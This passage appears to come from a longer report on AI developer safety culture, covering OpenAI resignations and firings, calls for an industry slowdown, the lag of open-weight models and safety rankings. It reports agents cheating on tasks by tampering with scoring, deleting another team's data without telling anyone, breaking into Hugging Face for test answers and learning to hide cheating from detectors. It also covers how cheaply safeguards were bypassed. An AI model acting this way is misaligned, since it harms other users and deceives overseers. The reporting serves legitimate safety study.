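David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

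Robinson thought the problem was the culture rather than a missing rule. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", finding problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he also said the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

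OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some more cynical online commenters said that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold, since acting on principle is easier for the rich. But a shareholder who publicly attacks the company also puts his own money at risk.

Robinson's account is one person's judgement, but it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. If he is right, trying to make OpenAI's staff care more would achieve little, because they already care. The company would have to change its habits, especially how long it waits between finding a problem and launching the next model.

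The day before his essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company had dismissed them. In a statement carried by 爱范儿, OpenAI said they had broken its policies on access to sensitive information and handled such information outside the proper procedures, destroying the trust its work required.

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute that account. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.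 OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still send it something the company is entitled to keep secret. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets. But he argued that outsiders needed to know what kind of information was involved before they could judge whether such a damaging step was justified. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had punished staff outside the safety teams in the same way for similar breaches.

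Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the executives could remove the researchers, and the researchers could only protest afterwards. The nuclear regulator's list of traits discussed earlier includes staff who don't fear retaliation for raising concerns. Even a justified dismissal can make people keep quiet if the company doesn't explain it. An OpenAI employee who saw something worrying that October would have had to decide whether to mention it to an evaluator without knowing exactly what the three had done wrong.

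By November the worry had spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared executives would choose profits over safety.

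These sources are anonymous, and the companies employ thousands of people, so the interviews can't show how common the fear is. Fear of what executives will do is also weaker evidence than what they have done. At the time of the interviews, both companies were holding back models much more powerful than the ones they sold.

Withholding models from release is only part of the answer, since the models in the Hugging Face incident were still internal when they did their damage. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. The spokesperson cited delays in the early training of a recent model, which had allowed time for better security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

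### Asking governments to slow everyone down

Many of the same leaders have asked for limits that would apply to all of them. According to Axios, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in a June blog post and warned about models improving themselves. In July, Dario Amodei and several of the company's co-founders signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Fortune lists Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the other signatories.

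In September Amodei published an essay on the same theme. Anthropic's alignment lead quoted it on X, adding that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Amodei repeated the message when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq.

Other industry leaders agreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Altman later praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits.

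Meanwhile, the companies kept working. In a September post on automating AI research, OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself, Fortune reported. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. Continuing this work need not be reckless, because OpenAI could take the safe early steps and stop before the dangerous ones. But it now knows about the danger, so continuing past the point where it can keep the work safe would be reckless rather than merely careless.

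Commercial interest doesn't explain these appeals very well. A limit on everyone might help keep Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in revenue, but it would also hold back the growth that Anthropic's new shareholders were paying for. The appeals fit better with the position Amodei and Hassabis had described in January, that they would like to slow down but do not trust their rivals to do the same. A chief executive who asks for a limit also loses nothing until a government grants it, and can meanwhile cite the lack of one as a reason to continue.

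American officials have responded inconsistently. The administration blacklisted Anthropic in February for insisting on restrictions, but later asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. They describe growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release. Some of the caution that companies show at launch may therefore come from officials rather than from the companies.

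The proposals in Congress described earlier deal mainly with liability, testing and the power to block unsafe models. A power to block releases would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model mostly responsible. Companies could also keep racing to train new models, and Amodei and Pachocki want governments to help them slow that race.

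## Whether the least careful developer can be reached

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down to their own disadvantage and published much about their own failures. But where several companies could cause a disaster, most of the danger may come from the least careful one, as in the earlier example of five developers, and there is little sign that this is either OpenAI or Anthropic. The case for changing developers' dispositions therefore depends on how many other developers there are, and on whether whatever makes one company careful also affects the rest.

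### How long the group stays small

Few companies can build the most capable models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts about four serious providers of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Many more companies release open-weight models, and these models are not far behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that on 1 September closed models held the first four places in a leading capability ranking and open-weight models the next four.

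Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days each open-weight model is behind closed ones, by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are longer than three months, especially for hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found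 a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and three months may be too short.

Bostrom made his exception for a technology that only a small group could use for several years. For any given level of AI capability, that period now seems to last between three and ten months. It is somewhat longer if counted from the day a company finishes a model, since Raschka starts counting when the public can use it.

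Only a fairly small group of developers has been able to build the newest systems, even as each older generation of models has become public, and its members alone decide whether to launch the most capable ones. Persuading them to be careful could remain useful for as long as few companies can afford to train such models, but their care cannot keep a dangerous ability from other people for long.

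The short gap also limits how much time a careful developer can take. A developer with a three-month lead over a model that anyone can download uses up two-thirds of it by spending two extra months on testing. Defenders can use the gap to fix weaknesses that closed models find, but a fix can reveal the weakness. A report of 29 October, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had produced working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

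### How much developers differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One of the tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store, but deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was using and told nobody.

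| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mainly assesses the companies themselves. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, where an A is 4.

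Grades for governance ran from B to F, and four companies failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that no company failed on information sharing, although six of the nine got grades in the D range. That fits the norm of publishing test results described earlier. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to launch.

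### What a model's behaviour reveals about its maker

OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest on both measures and xAI ranks near the bottom on both, which suggests that careful companies tend to make better-behaved models. But the link is loose. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, a larger difference than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Google may have improved its training between the two models or taken more trouble over one of them, and neither explanation requires its leaders to have changed what they want.

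A low score can also be misleading. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that when developers penalise the cheating they detect during training, a model may learn to cheat in ways they can't detect. They propose a method that avoids this, but have tried it only on small models. A developer could therefore get a low score either by being careful or by training a model to hide its cheating from tests like this one.

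The scores are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 4.1. On a different test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

OpenAI is the most awkward case for judging a company's character by its models. It had the best cheating score in December, five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. The break-in may have made the company more careful, or the company may have fixed only the particular fault that embarrassed it. It would be better to judge a developer by whether it ran the right tests before launch and what it did about a bad result. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence about OpenAI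 than the score of the model that replaced it.

### How care might spread

Developers copy each other's safety frameworks, as described earlier, and by mid-2026 Meta and xAI had published fuller ones. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index. Practices also spread from less cautious companies to more cautious ones. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, and the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic then planned to bring METR in to review its own incidents and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had found similar problems at about the same time, so Anthropic might have taken these steps without OpenAI's example.

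Carelessness can spread in the same way. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did. That condition makes a company's caution depend on its least cautious rival.

The least careful developers could improve without inventing anything. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured the cost of getting past the safeguards of four leading models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that includes only defences other developers already use.

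Chinese companies have done little of this copying. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, according to the index. The idea has reached Chinese research institutes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for dangers that Western frameworks also cover, such as self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, but as a laboratory's report it does not bind companies.

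Chinese developers also differ a good deal from one another. The testing company Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, taken from real conversations, and let the models act in a sealed environment. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4 per cent of runs and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2 per cent. MiniMax operates under the same government as Moonshot and could presumably do much of what Moonshot does.

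Staff who change jobs might carry good habits with them, but the evidence is anecdotal. The safest model in Arena's test, at 3.6 per cent, came from Thinking Machines, a young American company founded by former OpenAI staff. Yet the founders of xAI and Mistral also came from leading laboratories, and both companies failed the index. Job changes also tend to concentrate careful people at the companies that are already most careful, because worried employees leave careless ones, as Jan Leike did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

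Customers now have more information about the safety of AI models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, launched a safety score in December to help buyers choose (*Toward a safer future* (2026)), and Gray Swan's tracker has a similar purpose. A company that uses agents has a reason to avoid one that cheats half the time, but much less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers. Nobody has yet shown that a bad safety score reduces a developer's sales.

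Cloud providers could refuse to host models from developers that publish no tests, but the biggest providers are badly placed to police other developers. Amazon, Google and Alibaba build models themselves, and xAI runs its own data centres, so it depends less on cloud providers. Insurers have so far been more inclined to avoid AI risks than to set conditions for covering them, as the exclusions described earlier show.

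Law has probably done the most to reach companies that would not have acted on their own. Five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The reviewers thought these frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The French company Mistral came last in the index even though it was subject to European law from the start. However, the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

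The law matters even more in China. The institute attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to their regulatory environment, and criticises Z.ai's reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". Passivity has one advantage for reaching the least careful developer, because a single decision in Beijing could change all three companies at once. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require security assessments for many public services, but they do not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is the kind that did the damage at Hugging Face.

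For the handful of companies at the frontier, the extra gatekeeping could be fairly modest. Most of them already accept in principle that they should test for dangerous abilities, and a law could make this a minimum requirement. The law would need an outside body that can check the tests and stop a launch, and it would have to cover companies' internal use of their models. The United States and China would both need such a law, or the least careful developer might be in whichever country lacked one.

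### Released weights, newcomers and careless users

A company that sells access to a closed model can correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, but a company that releases weights cannot, because the copies stay on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. When the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

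Care is therefore effective only before release. Changing dispositions can still help, since Moonshot or Amazon could decide to keep its next model closed. But one developer that releases an equally capable model undoes the restraint of all the others. A reliable remedy would need a check before every release of a sufficiently dangerous model, in every country that can produce one.

Governments are a long way from that. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would also harm people who use open models for work that no company would sell them, such as speech recognition in Māori or diagnosing crop diseases on a phone with no signal. It would do nothing about weights already in circulation. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, interprets a warning from the English-speaking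 countries' cyber agencies as an admission that dangerous hacking abilities can no longer be kept to well-meaning users. If so, better defences are the only remedy left for those abilities.

New developers keep arriving. In April 2026 Xiaomi, better known for its phones, tied with Moonshot for the best open-weight model (Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026)). A newcomer had no part in forming the industry's norms and may have no safety team, but it can easily copy published methods, as Thinking Machines may have done. Gatekeeping for newcomers needs to be automatic more than strict. A rule triggered by the computing power used in training, like the one in the EU's AI Act, applies to unknown companies as well as famous ones.

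The hardest people to reach are those who run or modify somebody else's model. Suppose 20,000 organisations each run a downloaded agent, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 86 per cent. If nine in ten of the organisations became careful enough to eliminate their risk, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. Persuading them would be well worth the effort, but nobody has a list of these organisations, and a model's maker cannot know who downloaded it.

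The developer of a closed model can watch for reckless use and cut customers off, so a careful developer partly makes up for careless customers. With an open-weight model, that job falls to whoever supplies the computers or regulates the activity. Regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids could require tests before an agent gets control of anything important, much as they do for other equipment. That would reach most careless operators without changing their motives. It would not reach someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital, against whom the remedies are still the policing and defences that Bostrom had in mind.
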